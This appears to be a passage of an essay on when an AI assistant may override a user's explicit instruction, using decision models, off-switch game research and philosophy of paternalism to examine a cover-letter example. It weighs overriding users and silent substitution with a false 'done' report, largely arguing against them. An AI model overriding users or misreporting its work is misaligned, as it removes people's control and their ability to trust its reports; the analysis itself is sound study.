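An agent that discovers the employer's rule at 11:58 and can't wake the user must decide whether overriding her choice is likely to help her. That depends on how often the agent is right, how much a mistake would harm her, and what other options it has. A small decision model combines these factors. Its numbers are illustrative, and it counts only how good the outcome is for the user by her own standards.

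### Overriding compared with complying

Suppose an assistant doubts a user's explicit choice and has an alternative in mind. Let *p* be the probability that the alternative would serve her better. Complying is the baseline, with a value of 0. Overriding her gains *G* if the alternative really is better and loses *L* if it isn't. Any override, right or wrong, also costs *K*, which covers her annoyance, the time she spends checking the result, and her lower trust in the assistant afterwards. On average, overriding is worth:

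pG − (1 − p)L − K

It beats complying when:

p > (L + K) / (G + L)

In version B of the cover-letter case, where the assistant knows the employer's rule and the user doesn't, let *G* and *L* both be 10, and let *K* be 1. The threshold is then 11/20, or 55%. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, overriding is worth 7 − 3 − 1 = 3. If it has a 50% chance, overriding is worth 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, so the user would be better off if the assistant did what she asked.

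The assistant has to estimate *p* after taking her instruction into account. In the earlier example, 80% of applicants were better off keeping the paragraph, but only 14% of those who asked to delete it were. An assistant that used 80% as *p* would expect each override to gain 5, but each would lose about 8.

### Asking changes who the assistant has to beat

The assistant can usually tell the user what it knows and let her choose again. Suppose this costs *c*, mostly in her time, and she then picks the better option with probability *q*. If the alternative is better, she switches to it with probability *q* and gains *G*. If her original choice is better, she abandons it by mistake with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L*. Asking is therefore worth:

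pqG − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c

Subtracting this from the value of overriding gives the advantage of overriding over asking:

p(1 − q)G − (1 − p)qL − K + c

Compared with asking, overriding gains *G* when the assistant is right and the informed user would have chosen wrongly. It loses *L* when the assistant is wrong and she would have chosen rightly. If *G* equals *L* and *K* equals *c*, the expression simplifies to (p − q)G, so overriding beats asking only when *p* exceeds *q*.

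To justify an override, the assistant has to be right more often than the user would be if she had the same information. It may well be right more often than her original instruction, but that isn't enough. In version B, that instruction serves her only 30% of the time. If she chooses correctly 95% of the time once she knows about the rule, asking her is worth 5.5, after subtracting 1 for the burden of asking, and overriding is worth only 3. If she chooses correctly only 60% of the time, asking is worth 2, and overriding is better.

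With the same costs, the best response depends on *p* and *q* as follows:

| How often the informed user is right (*q*) | Comply if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Override if *p* is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | below 15% | 15% to 95% | above 95% |
| 80% | below 30% | 30% to 80% | above 80% |
| 60% | below 50% | 50% to 60% | above 60% |

There is good reason to expect a high *q* in version B, because once the assistant has told the user about the rule, she knows both the rule and whatever the hiring manager told her, while the assistant knows only the rule. But some users won't understand the explanation, and others will agree to anything. A user who always accepts the assistant's suggestion is right exactly as often as the assistant, so asking her achieves no more than overriding her. Asking a user who always repeats her instruction only wastes her time.

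*q* also depends on how well the assistant explains its doubt. A user learns almost nothing from "Are you sure?", but she can learn what she needs to know from a link to the employer's rule. If users often choose badly after hearing from an assistant, its developer should try a better explanation before concluding that the assistant ought to decide for them.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out similar thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it was in between, and opened her calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high. Horvitz noted that the thresholds should shift with the situation. For example, a program should be more confident before it acts if the user is absorbed in something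 else. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds themselves. But LookOut only guessed at what a user had left unsaid, so a wrong guess didn't contradict anything she had told it.

Researchers have recently built such calculations into agents based on language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules, with the largest gains when questions took more effort to answer. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) generates several possible questions and actions. It asks the best question only if that question's value, minus the burden of asking it, exceeds the value of the best action.

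A question is worthless if no answer would change what the assistant does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test that turns each decision into an optimization problem, so that a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Researchers can use these calculations to see whether an agent asked about the few facts that mattered. In the cover-letter case, the assistant needs to know whether the manager has told the user to ignore the website, but not why she dislikes academic life.

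### Why uncertainty favours deferring

The decision model resembles a well-known one about whether a robot would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or press the off switch. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much she values the action. Switching off has a value of 0.

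Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume that the human knows what the robot's action is worth to her, always makes the right decision, and can be consulted without any loss. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, but waiting is worth 7, because she stops the robot in the bad cases. This is the decision model with a user who is always right and no loss from consulting her, where overriding corresponds to acting and complying corresponds to switching off.

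If the robot is certain about the action's value, it has nothing to learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for her decision is then optimal only if she is perfectly rational, and even in that case it does no better than deciding without her. Similarly, an assistant in version C that had become certain of what the user "really" wants would have no reason to consult her. It would treat her disagreement as her mistake, even though it might be evidence that the assistant had misjudged her.

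Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes, which become rarer as more is at stake. They represent the robot's belief about the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is:

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is how strongly, on average, that probability responds to the action's value. E[π′] is close to zero if she decides more or less at random. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is very uncertain and she chooses well, and least useful when the robot has a strong expectation and she often overrules it for no good reason. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

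Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but an underconfident one will be of little use, which is a reason not to make assistants as uncertain as possible. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), studies a machine that estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If she isn't fully rational, the machine will defer to her only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not.

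### When the assistant and the user each know something

The human in the Off-Switch Game knows everything the robot knows, whereas the user in version B has never seen the employer's rule. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to cases where each side has private information. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and it knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

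| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for approval but can't tell the user which code it has. The user's best policy is to approve on a version 2.0 computer and refuse on a version 1.0 computer, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. This works better because the 1.0 code does little harm on the wrong computer, and the user can infer from the assistant's waiting that it has the 2.0 code. So always deferring can leave even a perfectly rational user with a perfectly loyal assistant worse off.

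The best policy changes if the assistant can tell the user which code it has. The user then approves only code that matches her computer, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without making the result worse. This strengthens the point about *q*, since a rational user who learns everything the assistant knows can decide at least as well.

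The same proof also shows that if the user could tell the assistant everything she knows, it could make every decision. In practice, it is much easier for the assistant to inform the user. In version B, it can state the rule in a sentence, while she would have to describe her savings, her commute and how she weighs them, some of which she may never have put into words. Garber and colleagues also assume that communication takes no effort and is never misunderstood. They show that limited communication can have odd effects, such as the assistant sometimes deferring less when there is one more message it can send.

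Asking the user can also fail if they don't realize what the question implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to give way. Its operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that grabbing an item from the shelf is dangerous. The payoff for grabbing it is 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would approve even if the robot asked. The robot predicts this and, because asking would reduce the payoff by 100, makes the dangerous grasp without asking.

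If she knows that the robot asks only when it has detected a danger, she can infer from the question that she should stop it. Tong calculates that asking is then worthwhile if the robot estimates more than about a 12% chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp. Unlike Tong's robot, which can only ask or not ask, an assistant can explain what it has found, but people don't always read explanations. A user who has clicked through forty pointless warnings will probably click through the one about the website, so an assistant that asks too often lowers *q* for the questions that matter.

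### Learning what a person wants from her orders

An assistant can also use a person's past orders to work out which new ones are mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. She knows how much she cares about each feature of the possible actions, and the robot can learn this from her orders. She doesn't always order the best action, but large mistakes are rarer than small ones. One kind of robot always obeys, while the other takes the action that best fits its estimate of her preferences.

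Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. Many orders together provide more evidence of her preferences than a single order does, so the robot can recognize an order that doesn't fit the rest. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by correcting them, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

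This is the strongest formal support here for overriding people, but it assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person might care about. Suppose a woman chooses flats mainly for their light, but the robot records only rent and size. Her choices will look erratic, and the robot will "correct" them. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the human obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed, a loss they call "rebellion regret". A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

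This could happen to an assistant in the doctorate example. Suppose it models applicants as caring only about their chances of getting an interview, and assumes that mentioning a doctorate always raises those chances. In that model, deleting the paragraph is never the best choice, however much an applicant wants an interview. The assistant therefore has to treat the instruction as a mistake, because its model leaves out the possibility that the user no longer wants to introduce herself by her doctorate.

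Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model can explain each order taken on its own. An adequate model should nearly always be able to explain the order. If the robot's model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, a robot that ran this check over ten orders did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. A developer could similarly infer that an assistant's model of users is probably too simple if ordinary requests often look irrational under it.

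Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Their model doesn't give the robot the option of asking the human. Even a robot that correctly recognizes that an order is out of character could do better by saying so, if the human is available and likely to choose well.

### When the assistant is less reliable than it thinks

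An assistant acts on its estimate of *p*, but what happens to the user depends on how often it is really right. The table uses the values from version B and assumes that the assistant always estimates its chance of being right at 70%:

| How often the assistant is really right | Override | Ask a user who is right 95% of the time | Ask a user who is right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
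| 70% | 3 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 50% | −1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 30% | −5 | 1.5 | −2 |

An assistant's overconfidence does twice as much harm when it overrides the user as when it asks her. If the user chooses well once informed, asking helps her even when the assistant is wrong 70% of the time, because she ignores most of its bad suggestions. The assistant therefore has reason to ask even when it estimates that overriding would be slightly better.

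An assistant can be right about its reliability on average and still override people too often. Suppose its alternatives are better in half of all cases, but it estimates the chance at 30%, 50% or 70%, equally often and more or less at random. Its average estimate is correct, but only the 70% estimates are above the 55% threshold for overriding, and those are too high. It expects to gain 3 per override but loses 1 on average. A developer therefore has to check how often the assistant is right in the cases where it would override someone.

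The assistant can also misjudge *q*. Suppose the user in version B hears about the rule and repeats her instruction, because the manager has told her to ignore the website. If the assistant takes the repetition as a sign that she hasn't understood, it will lower its estimate of *q* even though she has the better information.

Uncertainty isn't always a reason to consult the user, either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey and experimental study, notes that the best rule for deferring to a human expert doesn't hand over every case where the model is most uncertain. In those cases, the human may know no more than the model. For example, a user can't help much with an obscure point of employment law, but she can say whether her manager has spoken to her.

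### Irreversible actions and users who can't be reached

Higher stakes don't change the rule that *p* must exceed *q*, even though a user's mistake would harm her more. Suppose *G* and *L* are both 100 in version B, because the assistant is about to submit the application. With an informed user who is right 95% of the time, overriding is worth 39 and asking is worth 64, and the burden of the question is now trivial. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also describes work on series of decisions, where consulting a human in time is more valuable if an early mistake can't be undone.

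The rule does change when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If overriding and asking cost the same, overriding is better only when:

p / (1 − p) > (L / G) × q / (1 − q)

Suppose the informed user is right 90% of the time. If a wrong override would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good, the assistant has to be right more than 96% of the time. If the good would be three times the harm, it has to be right more than 75% of the time. Silent overrides usually do more harm when they're wrong than open ones, because the user can't correct them.

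If the user can't be reached, *q* no longer matters, and the assistant has to choose between complying and overriding. In the flat deposit case, the agent found the landlord's account on a list of known frauds while the user was on a plane. Suppose that withholding the payment saves her 100 if the account is fraudulent and causes her 5 in inconvenience if it isn't, with *K* at 1. The agent should then withhold it if the chance of fraud is above 6%. Sending the money to another account could lose her the full 100 if that account is the wrong one, so the threshold for doing so is just over 50% even if success would gain her 100. Pausing an absent user's action is therefore much easier to justify than replacing her choice.

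At 11:58 the agent can't pause without missing the application deadline. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of asking by 10, asking is worth −3.5, even with a user who would choose well. Overriding is still worth 3 if the agent's 70% estimate is accurate. But the size of that reduction depends on when the agent asks, and it would have been very small before the user went to bed.

### Handing over a decision

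A user can also choose to let an assistant decide. Economists have studied when a *principal*, such as an employer, gains by handing a decision to a better-informed *agent*, such as an employee, whose interests differ somewhat from hers. According to *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), she does better by delegating than by asking the agent for information and deciding herself, as long as their interests don't conflict too much relative to her uncertainty. Asking works less well because an agent who wants a different result has a motive to slant the advice.

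Suppose a user selling a bicycle can guess the best price to within about £30. An assistant knows the best price but always asks £10 less, because its developer profits from quick sales. If her loss is the square of the pricing error, it averages 900 when she guesses and is 100 when she delegates, so she gains by delegating even though the assistant doesn't fully share her interests. If the assistant asked £40 too little, her loss from delegating would be 1,600, and she should trust her own guess.

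Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interests is extreme. The principal's difficulty in Dessein's analysis is that she can't rely on what the agent tells her, so the result doesn't support letting every assistant decide without checking with the user. An assistant with no stake in the application can simply report the employer's rule, and the user loses nothing by keeping the decision. Dessein's result matters more for assistants whose developers gain from a particular choice. But *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that models like Dessein's assume the principal knows how far the agent's interests differ from hers, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

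Herrmann and colleagues work out when a person should delegate to an AI without knowing exactly what it values or how accurate it is. They find that she should be willing to hand over *any* decision only if the AI's values are almost perfectly aligned with hers and she trusts its judgments completely. Complete trust means that whenever she learns the AI expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she then expects the same. But delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense even if the AI's values differ a good deal from hers, because its better information may outweigh the difference. People already delegate to financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like.

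A user could sensibly let an assistant choose her flights without letting it decide whether she should change careers. If it may override her whenever it thinks it knows better, she is exposed to its judgment on every request, which comes close to delegating everything. Even when users choose to delegate, they can do it badly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) shows how this can happen when people delegate to save effort but are wrong about how closely an AI's choices match their own preferences.

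Dessein and Herrmann et al. explain when a user has reason to delegate a decision, but that reason doesn't entitle an assistant to take decisions she has kept. If she tells it to book whichever morning flight it thinks best and it books the nine o'clock, it has done what she asked, even if she would have preferred another flight. But if she tells it to book the seven o'clock, booking the nine o'clock overrides her, even if the assistant used the same reasoning about prices and delays.

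She can also delegate corrections. Before going to bed, she might tell the agent, "If you find that I've broken one of the employer's rules, fix it and tell me in the morning." If the agent finds the rule at 11:58 and keeps the paragraph, it is following her instructions.

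## If an assistant does know better, may it override?

A user who tells her agent to fix any rule violation overnight has let it make that decision. Suppose instead that she keeps the decision and gets it wrong. In a new variant of version B, the assistant tells her about the rule on the employer's website. The hiring manager has told her nothing and she wants the job, but she is sick of the letter and repeats her instruction to delete the paragraph. The assistant correctly believes that deleting it will lose her the job.

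The user's knowledge of her own life is no longer a reason to defer to her choice, and the assistant meets any standard for overriding her that depends only on how well the outcome serves her. Under line 2 of the epistemic argument, whoever knows more should decide, which here means the assistant. Anyone who still thinks the assistant should delete the paragraph needs a reason that holds even when the user is mistaken.

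### When following someone else works better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends a qualified version of line 2 in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). By his usual test, I have legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by treating my directives as binding than by weighing those reasons yourself. Suppose you want to pay exactly the tax you owe. If following an accountant's instructions gets you closer to that than reading the tax code yourself, you have good reason to follow them and to stop second-guessing her, since second-guessing would bring your own errors back in.

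The assistant seems to pass this test, because the reason for keeping the paragraph is the user's own wish to get the job. But Raz thinks authority varies from person to person and subject to subject. A government may have authority over most people about drug safety but not over an expert pharmacologist, and it may have none over a villager about the river he has lived beside all his life. In version A, the applicant who has spoken to the hiring manager is like the villager.

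Raz adds that authority is justified only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Marriage is an obvious exception, because most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matching program produced happier couples. Cover letters are harder to classify. The wording is a technical matter, like tax, if the user only wants an interview, but it is closer to marriage if she is deciding whether to go on presenting herself as an academic.

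Even if an assistant passes Raz's test, that gives the user a reason to follow its directives but doesn't justify the assistant acting for her when she ignores them.

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercive paternalism. She argues that people predictably choose means that defeat their own long-term ends, as when someone who wants a long life smokes. Because warnings haven't solved the problem and she thinks nudges are both manipulative and too weak, she would ban cigarettes. She denies that she is imposing her own ideals on people, since she wants to help them get what they already want.

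Conly sets four conditions for overriding a person's choice. The activity must conflict with the person's long-term ends, the measure must work, it must do more good than harm, and it must be the most efficient way to prevent the activity. The variant of version B arguably meets all four. Deleting the paragraph defeats the user's aim, keeping it would prevent that, the harm is some annoyance, and the assistant has already tried telling her.

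But Conly is mainly defending laws, which citizens can read, argue about and repeal. Nobody gets to debate an assistant's decision to override one applicant before it is made. The assistant also has to be right about that particular applicant, unlike an official who taxes tobacco, but we are assuming that it is.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues against rule by the wise. He grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to do it. His reply to such an expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a neighbour who is a much better gardener may be right that your roses are in the wrong bed, but that doesn't entitle her to move them while you are at work.

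Raz can answer that he never treated knowledge alone as a qualification for authority. An authority must also help people act on their own reasons, and someone who gets that help seems to have little to complain about. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that this may make it unwise to ignore an expert, but it doesn't give the expert standing to demand obedience. For example, if you ignore your accountant and overpay your taxes, you have been foolish but haven't wronged her.

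Estlund thinks people can be under an authority they haven't actually consented to. In one of his examples, a flight attendant orders passengers to help the injured after a plane crash. A passenger who refuses to recognize her authority is still under it, because his duty to the injured makes his refusal wrong. The applicant owes nobody a successful letter, so her refusing to put the assistant in charge doesn't seem wrong. Someone who believes in duties to oneself might disagree, but would need to show that the applicant has a duty to herself to get this job.

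Line 2 is therefore false as a general rule. An assistant's superior knowledge gives the user a reason to listen, and sometimes to hand over the decision, but it doesn't by itself give the assistant the right to decide. Conly could accept all this and still favour an override. An official who pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge doesn't need authority over him to make him better off. Her opponents have to explain why a benefit to the user isn't enough to justify an override.

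### An instruction as more than evidence

In a 2000 article on paternalism and contract law, Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because it involves putting one's own judgement or agency in place of another person's, on a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because one considers one's own superior. This needn't involve force, or even concern for the other person's welfare. In one of her examples, someone declines to help a friend build shelves because he thinks the friend relies too much on others. Declining because he was tired would not have been paternalistic.

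Dworkin's definition left open whether an assistant acts paternalistically when it openly refuses to delete the paragraph, since the user can easily delete it herself. On Shiffrin's account, the refusal is paternalistic if the assistant refuses because it thinks it judges letters better than she does, but not if it refuses because the business running the service has limited it to correcting grammar.

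Daniel Groll, in "Paternalism, Respect, and the Will" (2012), distinguishes two ways of taking a person's wishes seriously. Suppose a patient refuses an operation. Her doctor reasons that forcing it on her would cause great distress, adds this to the other drawbacks, and concludes that leaving her alone is best for her. Groll thinks the doctor has treated her will in the wrong way, even though he did what she wanted. He weighed her refusal as one consideration about her good, when it should have settled the matter regardless of the other considerations about her good.

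This is a serious objection to the decision model for overriding. In that model, an instruction is evidence about what would serve the user, and ignoring it carries a penalty for annoying her. An assistant following the model would usually comply, but for the same kind of reason as Groll's doctor. A larger penalty would make it comply more often but wouldn't answer the objection, because her instruction would still be one factor in calculating what is good for her.

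Conly reasonably replies that it is no insult to say someone is reasoning badly, because everyone has the biases she describes, including the people who write the laws. She also doubts that it is respectful to stand by while people wreck their own plans. If the applicant doesn't get the job she wanted, having been treated as an equal may not comfort her much.

Shiffrin and Groll object to the assistant acting in the user's place. They needn't object to its thinking she is wrong, or to its telling her so bluntly. A friend can tell you that your engagement is a disaster, but he shouldn't hide the wedding invitations. Their objection leaves open how serious a wrong it is to act in her place. Someone who considers it serious but not absolute could accept an override that saved the user's life and reject one that improved her chances at a job.

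It is also unclear whether a program can wrong anyone in this way. Shiffrin and Groll are concerned with one agent's attitude towards another, and an assistant may not have attitudes towards anyone. The developer's staff do, and if they decide that their product should overrule applicants who insist on a poor choice, they substitute their own judgement for that of millions of strangers, so the complaint can be made against them.

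### Choosing as practice

Mill gives another reason for restraint in chapter 3 of *On Liberty*. He argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they choose, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow stronger with use. A person could let others guide him along a good path without using any of them, but Mill asks what he would then be worth as a human being. Mill imagines automatons that build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and he thinks that replacing even his imperfect contemporaries with them would be a considerable loss.

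This argument doesn't weaken as assistants improve. If an assistant fixed every letter correctly, the user would get more interviews but less practice at judging what employers want. But she learns from a mistake only if she finds out about it, and an employer who rejects her letter may never explain why. Conly can add that people who can't buy cigarettes still have plenty of other decisions to practise on. A smoker who dies at fifty loses far more choices than the ban would have taken from her. Mill's argument is therefore strongest for choices that people make repeatedly and can recover from, and weakest for a single disastrous one.

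Mill's argument for exercising one's own judgement can also be used to justify overriding a user's wishes. Suppose she asks the assistant to choose between two drafts because she can't be bothered. If it matters most that she exercises her judgement, the assistant should refuse and make her compare them, but that would override her choice about how to spend her evening. In the same chapter, Mill also says that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", which supports respecting that choice. The assistant can offer her a comparison of the drafts and pick one if she still wants it to.

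### Do small choices count?

A user wants "utilize" in her letter, and the assistant is right that "use" would be better. Raz's proviso hardly protects her, because it matters little whether she decides this for herself. She would also lose very little of the practice in choosing that Mill valued. Groll's reason still applies, because it is her letter and she has said which word she wants. Changing the word would wrong her only slightly, but it would also improve the letter only slightly, and low stakes alone don't entitle an assistant to override people.

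Small overrides also add up. An assistant that changes a few words in every letter for five years will have given her a prose style she never chose. If she is happy to leave word choice to the assistant, though, it isn't overriding her.

The case for giving an assistant authority is stronger for choices that are technical and consequential, such as comparing the fees on pension funds. The user gains little by making these choices herself, and mistakes can be serious. People already delegate many of them to professionals, so an assistant can reasonably ask for the authority to make them. In choices about careers or marriage, respect, Raz's proviso and Mill's argument all favor letting the user decide, but her losses from a mistake may also be largest there. That makes it more tempting to override her, but also more harmful if the assistant is wrong.

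### Refusing openly and substituting silently

In the variant of version B, the assistant could openly decline to delete the paragraph, or it could move the doctorate into another sentence and say that it had finished. Only the open refusal lets the user respond by deleting the paragraph herself, trying another assistant, or explaining something the assistant has overlooked. We have assumed that the assistant is right, but no assistant can assume that in practice, and an open refusal gives the user some protection when it is wrong.

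Refusal and silent substitution also differ when the assistant is right. A refusal withholds the assistant's help but leaves the user in control of her letter, while a silent substitution takes that control from her, though she will send the letter under her own name. Even the arguments for overriding people don't fit secret edits well. Raz's account of authority concerns directives, and a secret edit gives the user no directive to follow. Conly defends public bans, and one of her complaints about nudges is that they manipulate people.

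A silent override works where an open one would fail, because a stubborn user would undo the open one within seconds. If only this letter mattered, deceiving her would get her the interview. But developers set policies for many letters. Once people know that an assistant sometimes reports a job as done when it has done something else, every user has to check everything it produces, including the work it did exactly as asked. They would have to do this even if every secret override were correct.

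Competition also can't discipline developers unless users notice refusals. In the *Model Spec* of October 2025, OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that those which restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. The *Model Spec* also tells the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is firmer. A business may restrict what Claude does, but it may not stop Claude telling users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. When ChatGPT switched models during sensitive conversations without labelling the replies, some users didn't know they might want to look elsewhere until they noticed the change.

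### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again on 29 October 2026, organizing it around five values that the company lists in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

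*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the new edition that addresses overriding more directly than those cited so far. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations that people didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement and undermines human agency. The second point is very close to Shiffrin's account of the wrong. OpenAI allows the model to help a user reflect, for instance before she sends an angry email that she may regret, but forbids it to treat a prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made, even when the prediction is correct.

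According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model that books a business trip to London should first propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and a day to finish. Once the user agrees to them, OpenAI's rules forbid the model from exceeding those limits, even if doing so would help the user. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline will waive it only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

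In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model finds an old order confirmation in which she told a different restaurant about her severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It considers both ordering without mentioning the allergy and adding the note without asking to be failures. The model can be almost certain that she would want the restaurant to know, but OpenAI objects that she disclosed the allergy in one setting and the model would be passing it on in another, so she should decide whether to share it.

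Other clauses are justified by what the model doesn't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her it is assuming they still apply and lets her correct it. If it could be sure that she still cared about predictable hours, it would have less reason to tell her about the assumption, though she might still want to see how it had ranked the offers.

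A rule against overriding users could become obsolete if its only basis were that models guess badly. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that some of its policies make up for models' limited intelligence or limited view of the user's situation. For example, it once told models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learned to do this in training. The same post gives another basis, which is that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It adds that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

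Users can set rules for their own future requests, within limits. Someone may ask the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model checks whether she wants an exception and orders the cake if she does. Clubic notes that the model shouldn't ask about cupcakes for her child's class. thezvi would like users to be able to set stricter rules that take considerable effort to undo. That seems reasonable for a delay that the user chose and can eventually end, but Mill's objection to irrevocable commitments would apply to a rule she could never cancel.

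### What Anthropic tells Claude, and the exceptions

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives several kinds of reasons against overriding users. Some concern knowledge, since Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or understand the wider situation, and every copy of a model can repeat the same mistake. The constitution also asks Claude to take people's projects seriously, however mundane or idiosyncratic, and to respect their choices, including ones Claude would not make, so this respect doesn't depend on the choices being good.

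For legal activities that endanger only the user, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally to err on the side of autonomy. The word "only" suggests a third reason to let her decide: she will bear the consequences. Goodin doubted that bearing the consequences makes anyone a better judge, but it can still be a moral reason. It has some force in the cover-letter case too, since she is the one who will be without a job.

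Neither company sorts its clauses by the reasons behind them. The classification below gives the reason that best explains each clause, though some clauses have more than one reason.

| What the developer asks of the model | Developer | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the user assumptions drawn from earlier conversations | OpenAI | Knowledge |
| Be cautious because the wider situation is often unknown | Anthropic | Knowledge |
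| Err towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user | Anthropic | Bearing the consequences, respect |
| Don't treat a predicted decision as one she has made | OpenAI | Respect |
| Stay within agreed limits even when exceeding them would help her | OpenAI | Respect |
| Respect choices the model wouldn't make | Anthropic | Respect |

Both companies allow exceptions. OpenAI has hard rules that no user can set aside, including rules against causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. Under the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a model should not provide self-harm instructions just because a user asks. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on their developmental needs. These exceptions resemble the ones Mill and Feinberg made for children and for people in no state to decide, though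 the hard rules also cover adults who are able to decide for themselves.

Another exception, in the October 2025 edition, is vaguer. It says that an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken, and that models should typically ignore instructions that don't apply. That makes sense when a user accidentally leaves out a "not". But read broadly, it would also let a model ignore the request to delete the doctorate because it suspects the user is wrong about employers. OpenAI's other rules about asking the user and respecting her final decision count against this reading, but the text would be clearer if it limited the exception to slips in expressing what she wants.

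Anthropic makes an exception for the user's long-term wellbeing. It wants Claude to give this appropriate weight without being paternalistic, and to avoid encouraging reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve. This reflection test is a sensible guide to what Claude should offer. But if Claude used it to refuse her request, it would be putting its guess about what she would think on reflection above what she says now, which OpenAI's rule about predictions forbids.

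thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Few people would defend inventing a death in the family. The variant of version B would be a more useful example, because the user has heard the relevant fact, she is competent to decide, and she is still wrong.

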